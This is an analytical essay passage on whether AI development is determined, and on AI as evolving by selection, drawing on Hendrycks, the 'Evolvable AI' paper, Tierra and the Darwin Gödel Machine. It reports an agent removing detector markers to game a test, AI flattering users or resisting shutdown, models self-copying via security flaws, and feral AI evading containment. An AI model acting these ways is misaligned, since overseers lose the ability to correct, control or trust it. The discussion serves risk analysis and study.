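Kelly takes Simonton's result as a sign that inventors are nearly interchangeable. That seems fair, but it doesn't make the inventions inevitable. With μ at 1, a rerun of the same period would miss 37 per cent of the original discoveries. On this model, Potter's 72 cases out of 190 correspond to a μ of about 0.9, and a rerun would miss about four in ten. His broader count of 105 gives a μ of 1.4, and a rerun would miss about a quarter. These figures are rough. The model gives every discovery the same μ, which can't be right. Some multiples also go unnoticed because inventors abandon their projects, and copying can be mistaken for independent invention.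 Thomas Hancock, for example, apparently began work on vulcanised rubber only after he got hold of a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

A determinist can reasonably reply that a discovery missed in one period will probably be made later. With μ at 1, the chance that it remains unmade falls from 37 per cent after one period to 5 per cent after three. The determinist can then still claim that the set of technologies is fixed, but not that each one arrives at a fixed date.

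Multiples are also limited as evidence because, as Potter points out, rival inventors draw on the same pool of technologies and materials. The case of Bell and Gray therefore shows roughly what would happen if history ran again from 1870. In Beatty's terms, it counts against unpredictability but reveals little about causal dependence, since both men worked from the same prior history.

### Civilisations that developed apart

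Peoples who had no contact with each other make a better test of whether technology follows a fixed path. Barnett and colleagues note that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from Europe for over 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs and Europeans both had irrigation, currency, cities laid out on grids, a hereditary nobility and officials who collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem societies face often has only one efficient solution, much as vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved camera-like eyes.

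Kelly relies more on the biological comparison. Hunters in the Amazon and in Borneo independently invented the blowgun, along with padded darts, a poison that kills animals without spoiling the meat, and a quill to carry the darts. They also hold the pipe in the same odd way, with both hands near the mouth, and swing the far end in small circles. Kelly sees this as convergent evolution, with the physics of blowing darts down a tube shaping the technology much as perches shape *Anolis* lizards.

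Kelly also tried to measure the order in which inventions arrive. The archaeologist John Troeng had catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that arose separately in three regions (Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia with Australia), and 22 of them also arose in the Americas. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the sequences and got a coefficient of 0.93 for the three regions and 0.85 for all four, where 1 is a perfect match.

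These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose that the coefficient is an ordinary rank correlation and that the 53 innovations fall into four broad eras of equal size. If every region went through the eras in the same order, but the order within each era was completely random, the expected correlation would still be about 0.94 (for k eras it is 1 − 1/k²). Some of the order is also necessary, because nobody can weave textiles before having thread. Kelly does give examples where the order has no obvious reason, such as pottery always coming before metalwork. But the catalogue includes only innovations that several regions made, so it can't show how many technologies arose once or never.

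The wheel is a difficult case for determinists. Barnett and colleagues list it among the inventions that separate civilisations converged on. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never on carts, even though the Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago finds this unconvincing, because people can push wheelbarrows and the Incas used llamas as pack animals. If he is right, the peoples of Mesoamerica never built carts even though they had everything they needed to do so.

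Inventions also don't always appear soon after they become possible. Asterisk describes a project to chart over 1,550 technologies and the links between them, a real version of the "tech tree" in strategy games. Glass-blowing began about 2,000 years ago, and someone could have made an hourglass soon afterwards. The earliest evidence of one is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after the first fully mechanical clocks. Perhaps water clocks worked well enough that nobody felt a need for hourglasses. The chart shows that technologies depend on earlier ones, but its maker says it can't be used to predict the next big technology.

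### Fixed function, variable form

Kelly is a milder determinist than Barnett and colleagues. He thinks the general idea of an invention is inevitable, but not the particular version. At least 23 people made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison, using different filaments, wires and bases. Kelly compares the light bulb in general to a biological archetype, and Edison's bulb to a species.

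The inventor Danny Hillis gave a rough picture of how the number of rival inventors shrinks at each stage. Perhaps 10,000 people see that electricity could provide light. Of those, 1,000 think of a glowing wire in a sealed bulb, 100 work out the details, 10 build something that works, and one gets the world to adopt it. So the closer an invention comes to being a product, the fewer people could have replaced its inventor.

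Wartime physics provides a cleaner example because secrecy kept the teams apart. The historian Spencer Weart found that six teams, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, each derived the four-factor formula, which engineers use to calculate whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. They wrote it differently and made different assumptions. Four teams treated it only as theory, while two used it in their experiments, and one of those two later built a bomb. All six arrived at the same formula because the physics was the same, but how each team used it affected who built a bomb first.

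The form a technology takes can also depend on who has money to spend. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes the household refrigerator's electric motor to the electricity industry's influence over consumers decades ago, when gas refrigerators were a real alternative.

### Selection among societies

So far, determinism describes a pattern without explaining its cause. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed an explanation in 2015, which he called military–economic adaptationism. Societies differ in which technologies they adopt, and some technologies make their adopters richer or stronger in war. Those adopters conquer their neighbours, outcompete them or frighten them into copying. Eventually, nearly every surviving society uses the powerful technology, including societies that would have preferred a world without it. Incentives and selection among societies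 can therefore give technology a direction even if nobody wants the result.

This roughly meets Lewontin's conditions, with imitation and tradition in place of genes. The selection can also be peaceful. If adopters grow by 3 per cent a year and everyone else by 2 per cent, an adopter's economy will be twice the size of an initially equal non-adopter's after about 70 years.

Dafoe's main condition concerns scale. Choice and culture can decide what happens in one firm or town while competition decides what happens across a continent over a century. The Amish can do without cars because a state with cars surrounds and protects them. The mechanism itself implies several other conditions:

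- There have to be rivals, and no agreement that binds them.
- The advantage has to go to the adopter, and it has to be large compared with everything else that makes societies rich or strong.
- It has to arrive before the society changes for other reasons.
- Nothing else can do the job nearly as well.

Barnett and colleagues use the last of these to answer the objection that governments have held back nuclear power. A country without nuclear power can burn coal or gas, so it loses little by restricting it. They think the proper test is nuclear weapons, which have no substitute and were built by many countries despite efforts to stop them. They add that human cloning would take many decades to give anyone an advantage.

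The mechanism could apply to more than weapons. *Engines of Power*, by Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe, says that the most profound military changes arguably come from general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. AI looks like another, which would make it unusually hard for a great power to refuse.

Selection of this kind explains why a technology spreads once someone has it, but not why someone invents it. Similarly, we can't tell from the doubling times in Spiegelman's test tube when the resistant mutant will appear. The condition about rivals could also stop holding. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit objects that humanity is not a very coordinated agent now but seems to be becoming more of one, and a civilisation acting with intent could choose its way through the tech tree. Barnett and colleagues leave this possibility out.

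### Kurzweil and the claim about dates

Unlike most determinists, the inventor Ray Kurzweil is specific about when things will happen. In a 2001 essay, he set out his law of accelerating returns, which treats biological evolution and technology as one process in which each stage produces tools that make the next come faster. In his simplest model, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V is the speed of computing. More knowledge allows faster computers, so V = aW. Faster computers add to knowledge more quickly, so dW/dt = bV. Together, these give dW/dt = abW, so knowledge grows exponentially.

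Kurzweil's main evidence is that the amount of computing a dollar buys kept rising throughout the twentieth century, while engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. This fits Kelly's distinction, since the trend outlasted each device behind it. Kurzweil extended the curve and has long forecast human-level AI for 2029.

Knowledge grows exponentially only if adding to it stays equally easy. If each new piece gets harder to find in proportion to what people already know, then dW/dt = bV/W. Since V is proportional to W, the Ws cancel, and knowledge grows by the same amount each year. Kurzweil replies that a new technology takes over whenever progress in an old one levels off. This has happened several times in computing, but chip-makers also planned their investments around the pace they expected, so the regularity came partly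 from people keeping to a schedule.

### Rare events and long delays

In a reply to Barnett and colleagues, Ilija Lichkovski denies that accidents average out. He thinks influence over history follows a power law, with a few events and people mattering far more than the rest. On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning a false alarm and did not report an attack. Lichkovski argues that if Petrov had followed protocol, there might be no advanced civilisation left.

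His other main example is movable type. Printers in China had it centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but it didn't change society there as it later did in Europe, because Chinese has thousands of characters and casting type for all of them was too much work.

One of Lichkovski's colleagues, who writes as senyakk, gives the determinist's answer in *Human agency at stake*. Europeans reinvented movable type, which suggests that people needed it. Local conditions delayed its effects, and digital typography now handles Chinese with ease. Cornelius Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, but submarines lacked adequate propulsion and a supply of air, so navies found no use for them in combat for almost two centuries. On this account, a technology is bound to arrive, but when it arrives and how people use it can vary. Discussing Petrov, senyakk grants that a catastrophe could stop the process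 altogether.

How much accidents matter depends on how the delays between inventions are distributed. If each of 25 inventions needs the one before it and takes 10 years on average, with a typical spread of 10 years either way, the whole chain takes 250 years on average. Its spread is only about 50 years (10 × √25) because long and short waits partly cancel, and that much variation is compatible with determinism. But if the waits follow a power law in which a delay ten times as long is a tenth as common, a single delay can outweigh all the others, and averaging doesn't make the date predictable. The 1,300 years between blown glass and the hourglass suggest that very long delays do happen, at least where few people were looking for the next invention, whereas a great many people are working on AI.

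Drago's complaint is harder to answer. He says that Barnett and colleagues can explain away any exception: if a possible technology never appears, they can say it didn't offer a decisive advantage, and if it appears late, they can say it was further off than it seemed. To answer him, a determinist would have to name a technology beforehand, explain why it is decisive, and say how long rivals could do without it.

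### What the view predicts for AI

Barnett and colleagues predict AI agents that replace human workers in virtually every job, rather than tools that help them. For example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a company with a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Wherever human effort is the bottleneck, they argue, firms that remove the need for it will beat firms that don't, and nations that refuse AI will fall far behind. If they are right, several laboratories should reach similar abilities at about the same time, and a ban in one country should move the work elsewhere.

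The prediction has no date, which makes it hard to refute. It would still be doubtful if machines able to do whole jobs became cheap and reliable, the countries that used them gained an advantage, and rival powers did not adopt them for decades. It would also fail if people working with AI continued to outperform AI alone, because replacing people would then give no competitive advantage.

Determinists disagree about how much else is settled. If Kelly is right, AI in general was inevitable, but neural networks, chatbots and the character of any particular system need not have been. Whether AI shares human aims could then be one of these details, and still be open. Dafoe's mechanism is less comforting because it favours whatever makes a society powerful, whether or not its people benefit. Keller calls himself a technodeterminist in *Water Above the Ocean* and worries about this, because a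 government that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to treat them well.

Barnett and colleagues want to speed up automation, which Drago thinks contradicts their determinism. It doesn't quite, because they accept that people can change when automation happens. That timing matters a good deal if societies need time to prepare. Keller draws a comparison with the end of the British Empire, which he thinks was inevitable. Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead.

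## The view that AI systems evolve by natural selection

Competition may select among machines as well as among the societies that use them. Samuel Butler suggested this in 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the newspaper *The Press* in Christchurch, New Zealand. He thought usefulness to people did for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. People built more of the machines that served them well, so machines had ancestors and descendants. The pocket watch had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Some machines kept useless parts that their ancestors had needed, much like the whale's pelvis.

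The letter is playful (Butler imagines "a fertile union between two steam engines"), but it raises a serious problem. Although Butler admitted that machines couldn't reproduce without people, he didn't think this made people safe. He argued that because people want better machines, they keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves and spend more of their own lives tending them. He expected machines to become people's masters and to treat them kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because machines would still need people. His remedy was to destroy every machine at once, and he added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

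### Hendrycks's argument

In Butler's letter, people do all the selecting, which ought to produce machines that suit people. Dan Hendrycks revived the idea that machines evolve by selection in 2023 and tried to explain why the result might be machines that don't suit people.

Hendrycks begins with Lewontin's conditions. AI systems vary, and he expects them to keep varying, because a company, an army and a private user want different things from them. They pass on features, since developers modify old models, reuse the data and designs that worked, and imitate their rivals. New systems don't have to resemble old ones exactly. AI systems also differ in fitness, by which Hendrycks means how widely a design spreads. Web browsers show how a design can spread without anything that looks like reproduction. Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, and its replacement, Edge,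 runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design spread even into its rival's product.

The argument so far could apply to any successful product, but Hendrycks adds that competition takes the choice away from the people who seem to be making it. Suppose a company's staff check every decision its AI makes and correct nothing for months. If a rival then saves money by dropping its checks, the company has to do the same or lose business. An army that faces a faster enemy is in a worse position. Similarly, an AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told only not to get caught. Wherever breaking the law gives an advantage, the second AI does better, and careful owners fall behind careless ones.

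The last step concerns which traits spread. An AI can spread by being useful, but also by seeming useful, for example by telling users what they want to hear. A firm will hesitate to switch off an AI that has become part of its daily work, so more AIs of that kind will stay in use. Hendrycks calls these traits selfish, in the biological sense that they spread their bearer's information at the expense of others. The word implies nothing about motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, restates the argument and even counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build AIs that are more intelligent but harder to interpret, because this reduces human control. This use of the word is so broad that it could cover a tool that did exactly what an engineer asked, so the claim that selfish AIs will spread is less alarming in this sense than it sounds.

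Boudry points out in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that most warnings about AI reach a similar conclusion by a different argument, called instrumental convergence. This is the idea that an AI clever enough to plan will protect itself, because it can't achieve its goal once somebody has switched it off. Unlike that argument, Hendrycks's doesn't require an AI that reasons about its own survival. A program that is hard to remove will tend to last longer than one that is easy to remove, even if neither has anything like a wish to survive.

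Natural selection has also produced vampire bats that feed hungry neighbours and worker ants that never breed, so perhaps it could produce kind machines. Hendrycks doubts it, because each sort of cooperation has its conditions. The bats can expect the favour back, whereas an AI far more capable than people would gain little from their help. The ants help relatives. Biologists summarise that case in Hamilton's rule, under which a gene for helping spreads if

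r b > c,

where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the helper, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is ½, so a sacrifice pays if it brings the sibling more than twice what it costs. Between people and AI r is roughly zero, and no realistic benefit is large enough. Two copies of one model resemble identical twins, with r equal to 1, so selection would favour any help between them that was worth more than it cost, including help against people. But all of this applies only once AI spreads without people's approval. As long as people decide what gets copied, an AI can spread by helping them, whether or not it is related to them.

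### How small advantages add up

Hendrycks doesn't need selfish traits to bring a large advantage. Suppose that 1 per cent of the AI agents in use belong to a variant that multiplies by 1.10 at each step, while the others multiply by 1.05. If p is the variant's share, the ratio of the variant to its rival after t steps is

p_t / (1 − p_t) = [p_0 / (1 − p_0)] × (1.10 / 1.05)^t.

The ratio of the variant to its rival starts at 1 to 99 and has to reach 1 to 1, so t = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05), or about 99 steps. After 50 steps the variant still makes up only 9 per cent of the population, and an observer might not worry. After 198 steps it makes up 99 per cent. The rival never shrinks, and by the time the variant reaches half the population, the rival is about 125 times as numerous as at the start. If a step is a week, the variant goes from 1 to 99 per cent in less than four years.

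The calculation assumes that the advantage stays the same as the variant becomes common and its surroundings change. It also assumes that every copy inherits the trait and that nobody removes the variant on purpose. If inspectors removed one copy in twenty at each step and left the rival alone, the variant would multiply by only 1.045 (1.10 × 0.95) and its share would fall. Starting the variant at 1 per cent also obscures the role of chance. A new variant normally starts as a single copy, and in a standard model of a population of constant size, a single copy with an advantage this small dies out by chance about nine times in ten. A trait that selection favours may therefore never become established, or may do so only after arising several times.

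Deliberate redesign matters even more for AI, and the formula leaves it out. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites because nothing in it is specific to biology, puts it back. If z is any measurable trait and w is the number of copies that an individual leaves, the average of z changes in one step by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄,

where a bar means an average and Δz is the difference between a parent and its copies. The covariance term is selection: it is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term covers everything that alters the trait between one version and the next.

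Suppose developers score each model from 0 to 1 on how hard it is to switch off. Half the models score 0.2 and leave one copy each, and the other half score 0.6 and leave 1.2 copies on average. Selection then raises the average score from 0.40 to about 0.418 in one step. But if developers also lower each new version's score by 0.02, the average falls to about 0.398. The selfish trait declines even though Lewontin's conditions hold and selection favours it. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on the relative sizes of selection and the developers' corrections, which nobody has measured for AI. He expects competition to keep the corrections small. That seems more plausible for traits that developers can't easily detect, since they have to notice a trait before they can correct it.

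### Evolvable AI

In "Evolvable AI", published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, virus evolution researcher Müller, AI researcher Steels and theoretical biologist Szathmáry make a more biological version of the argument. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. A chatbot whose developer updates it twice a year doesn't fit this definition well, but a population of agents would fit if they copied their own instructions and tools with changes, and persisted or disappeared according to how well the changes worked.

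Müller and colleagues distinguish two settings in which AI systems could evolve. In the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, as they do in domestication. In the ecosystem scenario, nobody does this, and variants that spread, hold on to resources or evade restrictions become more common. Such variants are feral AI, subject to blind selection.

Developers already do this kind of breeding with programs called Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which vary the written instructions that steer a language model and keep the ones that work best. Another program, AutoML-Zero, started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered some core ideas of machine learning. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists these among the paper's examples and notes that people shape nearly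 all of them through benchmarks and test environments.

Müller and colleagues expect AI to evolve much faster than organisms do, partly because it can inherit acquired improvements. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a predecessor of Darwin who believed in it. A blacksmith's children aren't born with his strong arms, because building muscle doesn't change the genes he passes on. But an AI agent that works out a better way to search a database can save the method in its memory or code, and every later copy will have it.

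AI can also take useful parts from unrelated systems. Developers can change how a model behaves without retraining all of it by plugging in an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights. They can also merge two models by combining their weights. Bacteria do something comparable when they pick up a gene for antibiotic resistance from another species without waiting for the right mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports that Müller and colleagues think a language model could go further by predicting what it needs to do to survive and replicate, then finding code that does it.

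Such a model would evolve quickly, but its evolution would differ somewhat from the process Darwin described, because it would produce the variants it needed, guided partly by its own foresight. This evolution might be harder to control than ordinary natural selection. It would also be harder to predict from biology, because biologists have never studied a lineage that could read its own code and plan improvements.

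### Why partial control can backfire

Müller and colleagues expect attempts to contain AI to have the same effect as antibiotics, which kill most bacteria but let resistant ones spread. They think any imperfect control of AI reproduction will select most strongly for whatever helps AI escape that control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They conclude that human control must be "absolute and complete".

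A simple calculation supports the warning but not quite the conclusion. Suppose that security teams delete unauthorised copies of an AI so quickly that each copy makes only 0.8 new ones on average. One escaped copy then leads to about five in all, counting itself (1/(1 − 0.8)), before the line dies out. But if one of the five hides better and makes 1.2 copies on average, its line can keep growing. The teams can therefore miss some copies, as long as they keep the average below one for every variant that appears before the line ends. Tighter control lowers the average and also leaves fewer copies in which a resistant variant could arise. At an average of 0.99, one escaped copy would lead to about a hundred, so there would be twenty times as many chances for a resistant variant to arise.

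The eradication of smallpox shows that imperfect control can sometimes succeed. Boudry mentions smallpox as the one infectious disease that people have eradicated, and vaccinators did this without reaching everybody. But this is a single success in centuries of trying, and the virus couldn't study the vaccination campaign and look for gaps.

Müller and colleagues see danger in the breeder scenario too. Farmers have selected cows for milk and wheat for large grains, and neither trait helps the cow or the wheat to get away. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which does help a system to deceive people or evade restrictions. Breeders could thus lose control gradually by getting exactly what they selected for. (Boudry's main reply is that breeders can select for obedience as well.)

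An AI also would not have to be more intelligent than people to do harm. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects in ways that help it spread. Photosynthetic bacteria filled the ancient atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier forms of life. Müller and colleagues therefore argue that people should start worrying when AI becomes able to evolve, which could be well before it matches human intelligence.

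### Tierra

The best evidence for the ecosystem scenario comes from small digital worlds. The ecologist Tom Ray built the most famous one, Tierra, on a laptop more than thirty years ago. Each organism in Tierra was a short program that copied itself into free memory on a simulated computer. Occasional copying errors produced variants. Memory and processing time were limited, so programs that copied themselves faster left more descendants. Ray put in a single ancestor, and tens of thousands of different self-copying programs evolved from it. They couldn't escape to other machines because they could run only on the simulated computer.

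The programs became shorter, since a program with fewer instructions takes less time to copy. Then parasites evolved that had no copying instructions of their own and used a neighbour's. As *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains, Ray had stopped programs from writing into each other's memory, so none could overwrite a neighbour, but a program could still run a neighbour's instructions. The parasites were short and therefore fast to copy, but they could only reproduce near a host.

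Hosts that resisted the parasites spread next, followed by parasites that overcame that resistance and hyper-parasites that exploited the parasites. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* adds that programs later began to recombine their code, a primitive form of sex, and to cooperate, and that cheats then invaded the cooperators.

Ray never wrote a score that rewarded parasitism or anything else. *Creativity in Evolution* calls this kind of selection intrinsic, meaning that it results from limited resources and that a program's fitness depends on which other programs are around at the time. The designer still has some influence. Ray chose how much memory there was and which instructions a neighbour could use, and parasites of this sort could not have arisen if programs had been unable to run each other's code.

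Parasites also appear in digital worlds other than Ray's. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, started a simulation with one hand-made program that could copy others, allowed occasional copying errors, and got short parasites almost immediately. Such parasites can wipe out the whole population, including their hosts, unless walls or distance keep some hosts out of reach. In this simulation, the copying programs also became shorter, then evolved a way to slow copying, which reduced the parasites' advantage.

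These results are good evidence that blind selection tends to produce cheats wherever one thing can copy another. They are weaker evidence about advanced AI, because the programs were tiny and nobody was trying to stop them. Selection in Tierra also favoured shorter, simpler programs, at least at first, because they took less computing time to copy. A very large AI model needs expensive hardware, while a small one can run on far more computers. If models did spread without human control, blind selection might favour those that were small and good at hiding over the most intelligent ones.

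### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people control the scoring. The name comes partly from the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 as a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are almost impossible to find in practice, so Zhang and colleagues, in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), replaced the proof with a test.

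The system evolves coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the program around it, including its instructions, tools and way of organising work. Only the program changes, while the model's weights stay fixed. The system keeps an archive of agents, starting with one. In each round it picks parents from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring so far. A parent looks at records of its own failed attempts, suggests an improvement and edits a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems, adding it to the archive if it still works and discarding it otherwise. Keeping mediocre agents matters because a change that brings little benefit at first may lead to a better one several generations later.

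The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Versions of the system without the archive, or without self-modification, did worse.

The process meets Lewontin's conditions, but it clearly fits the breeder scenario, because the researchers set the criterion by choosing the problems, and the agents can't change how the system picks parents or maintains the archive. Even so, when Zhang and colleagues tried in a separate experiment to stop agents from claiming that they had used tools when they hadn't, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' detector relied on. This is only one case, and the researchers noticed it. But the agent scored perfectly without behaving as they wanted, and it did so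 in a closed test where no agent was competing for customers or trying to survive.

Later systems give people, the breeders in this analogy, a little less control. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates how promising an agent is from all its descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, let agents change the procedure by which they improve themselves. An agent that can change how variants arise has taken over part of the breeder's job. If it could also decide which variants to keep, and by what standard, people would no longer be doing that job.

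### A new major transition?

Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could be a major transition, a term that Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith made famous in 1995. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* gives chromosomes as an example of such a transition. Genes that once copied themselves separately became joined and were then copied together. This reduced conflict between them and allowed gene networks to evolve that separate genes could never have formed. The genes may have joined for a mundane reason, such as selection for efficiency, but their joining changed what could evolve afterwards.

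By this standard, Müller and colleagues see early signs in AI. Adapters and merged models are new ways of passing on information, and teams of agents are starting to work as larger units. But two thresholds remain, because people still supply the electricity, hardware and repairs, and developers' rules still limit how far AI can evolve by itself. When the paper appeared, Müller and colleagues did not think any known agent could fully replicate itself, though in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) they cite tests in which models copied themselves to other computers by exploiting security flaws. Szathmáry warns of a transition in which AI would "replace or at least dominate humans".

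Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, distinguishes two kinds of evolutionary transition in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. Some change only how information is stored and passed on. Others also create a new individual on which selection acts as a whole, as when single cells gave rise to animals. What Müller and colleagues report about AI fits the first kind much better than the second. A team of agents that works well together isn't yet an individual in this sense.

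Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that growing dependence on each other could turn people and AI into a single evolutionary individual, with selection acting on the combination. The complex cell is a precedent. It arose when one microbe came to live inside another. The inner microbe's descendants are now the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy, and neither we nor they can live without the other.

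For selection to act on such a combination, children would have to inherit it. Rainey's earlier article considers one way this could happen, in which a child's device starts with algorithms copied from its parents' devices. Families whose people and algorithms worked well together might then have more surviving children, and both halves of the partnership would spread. But if one kind of partnership had the same small advantage as the variant in the earlier calculation, it would need about 99 human generations, or some 2,500 years, to go from 1 per cent of families to half. Developers replace their models every few months, so selection on families could hardly keep up, and selection among the AIs alone would have plenty of time to change them in some other direction.

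The two proposals also imply different dangers. If AI is a separate lineage, the danger is that it will take resources that people need. If it is merging with people, an AI that harmed its human partner would harm itself, but people might lose the ability to live independently. Butler included both ideas in one short letter, in which machines gain supremacy over people but the interests of the two remain "inseparable".

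### Measuring evolvability

If the danger starts when AI becomes able to evolve, somebody has to be able to tell when that has happened. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios but object that regulators can't enforce it until they can measure it. They propose that an assessor look for five properties in an AI system:

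- It can start new copies of itself.
- Changes to its instructions, memory, tools or code persist and pass to later copies.
- It has some means of producing variation, such as rewriting its own code or merging with other models.
- Something selects among the variants, whether a benchmark, a market or the need to evade deletion.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

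The assessment would cover the whole system, not just the model. A harmless model could become part of an evolving population if its owner gave it a lasting memory, tools and permission to start new copies. Rana and Singh also want developers to keep records of descent, so an inspector could trace a bad trait back through every adapter and merge. Before releasing a system, developers would have to meet conditions such as barring it from renting computers by itself and testing that it shuts down on command.

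This is more practical than a general warning, but most of the proposed thresholds are prohibitions without numbers. One obvious quantity to measure would be the average number of new copies that each unauthorised copy makes before somebody deletes it. Epidemiologists use the same measure for infections. A laboratory could estimate it in a sealed network, and a result approaching one would be a clear reason to stop, even if the AI seemed otherwise unremarkable.

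### A direction without a goal

The programs in Tierra shrank as predictably as the resistant RNA spread in Spiegelman's test tube, though none of them had the goal of becoming shorter. Selection has a direction whenever some traits raise the rate of copying in many different surroundings. Staying in use, obtaining resources and not getting deleted are such traits, so populations that start out very different may all move towards them. The direction can change, however, because the other members of the population are part of the surroundings. In Tierra, the original parasites lost their advantage once resistant hosts were common.

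On this view, AI will therefore become better at whatever gets it copied. As long as customers and armies decide which systems are copied, that will include real ability, along with flattery and anything else that makes a system hard to give up. Stronger competition should produce more of these traits, and partial restrictions should produce AI that is better at avoiding them. If AI starts to spread by itself, cheats and parasites should appear long before any AI with a grand plan. The view provides no timeline and no reason to expect neural networks rather than another design. It also gives little reason to expect AI to share human aims, since an AI shaped by blind selection would care about people only if caring helped it to spread.

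Researchers can already test some of this. Developers publish many models whose weights anyone may download, modify and pass on, and the number of modified versions of a model is a rough measure of its fitness. If Hendrycks is right, models that flatter their users or resist correction should have more descendants than equally capable models that don't, and the difference should be largest where competition is strongest. If such models stayed rare over many generations in an open market, without anyone working to remove them, that would be strong evidence against his argument.

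## The view that people breed AI as they breed animals

Dogs vary, inherit traits from their parents and leave different numbers of puppies, so they meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do. Yet people have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, largely by killing aggressive dogs or stopping them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich think today's AI resembles these dogs more than it resembles wolves. On this view, people direct AI's development with foresight, because they decide which systems to copy and can choose the traits they want.

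Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets the minimal conditions for natural selection. They object that Hendrycks starts from this minimal definition but needs a narrower one to reach his conclusion. A breeder's choices count as natural selection under the minimal definition, but the evidence that natural selection makes creatures selfish comes from species that nobody was breeding. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who does the selecting, but we need to know that to predict which traits will spread.

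### How Darwinian is AI?

Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He places populations in what he calls Darwinian spaces, whose dimensions are features that can vary, such as how accurate the copying is, how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck, and how smooth the fitness landscape is. The landscape is smooth if small changes to an organism usually make only small differences to its fitness. Wild animals and plants are mostly standard cases. Most computer viruses are marginal because they multiply at different rates but have no source of new variation. Empires are also marginal because they grow at different rates but don't clearly reproduce.

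Variation in AI has a different source than in the standard cases of evolution. When a cell copies its DNA, it at first gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, and proofreading and repair reduce the error rate to one in ten billion or lower. Computers usually copy files perfectly, so copying errors would produce very little variation for selection to act on. AI models differ mainly because people retrained, modified or redesigned them.

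Useful features also pass sideways between AI lineages, which matters because selection works on whole packages of traits. Suppose a deceptive model sells well because it has an excellent memory system. In a strictly branching family tree, the deception would spread along with the memory. But a rival company can copy the memory system and leave the deception out, so Boudry and Friederich think selection loses some of its grip when lineages mix. (Mixing can also spread a bad trait faster, if developers copy it without noticing.)

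Evolution and engineering also differ in the size of their steps. A wild population usually evolves through small changes, and it tends to get stuck where every small change would lower its fitness. Engineers can get past such points with larger changes because they partly understand what they are changing. Aircraft designers, for example, use aerodynamics to rule out wings that would never fly.

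Boudry and Friederich think intelligence matters more when people decide which variants to keep than when they propose new ones. Some plant breeders, for example, expose seeds to radiation to cause random mutations, then grow the plants and keep the good ones. The variation is as blind as it is in nature, but the crop still ends up suiting the breeder.

### Domesticated does not mean safe

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are a doubtful case, since most of them choose their own mates. AI clearly meets this test. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models and made slightly different copies of itself.

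This test concerns control, not temperament. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army that selected AI systems for killing efficiently would have domesticated them in this sense too. Breeders choose the direction of domestication, so it is much easier to change than a direction set by physics or blind selection.

Breeders also don't always know what they are selecting for. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which people breed towards a goal, from unconscious selection, in which they change a breed unintentionally by favouring some animals over others. AI companies select methodically when they test a model for obedience, while customers select unconsciously when they choose the chatbot that agrees with them. Boudry and Friederich attribute AI's direction to foresight, but some of the selection happens without it.

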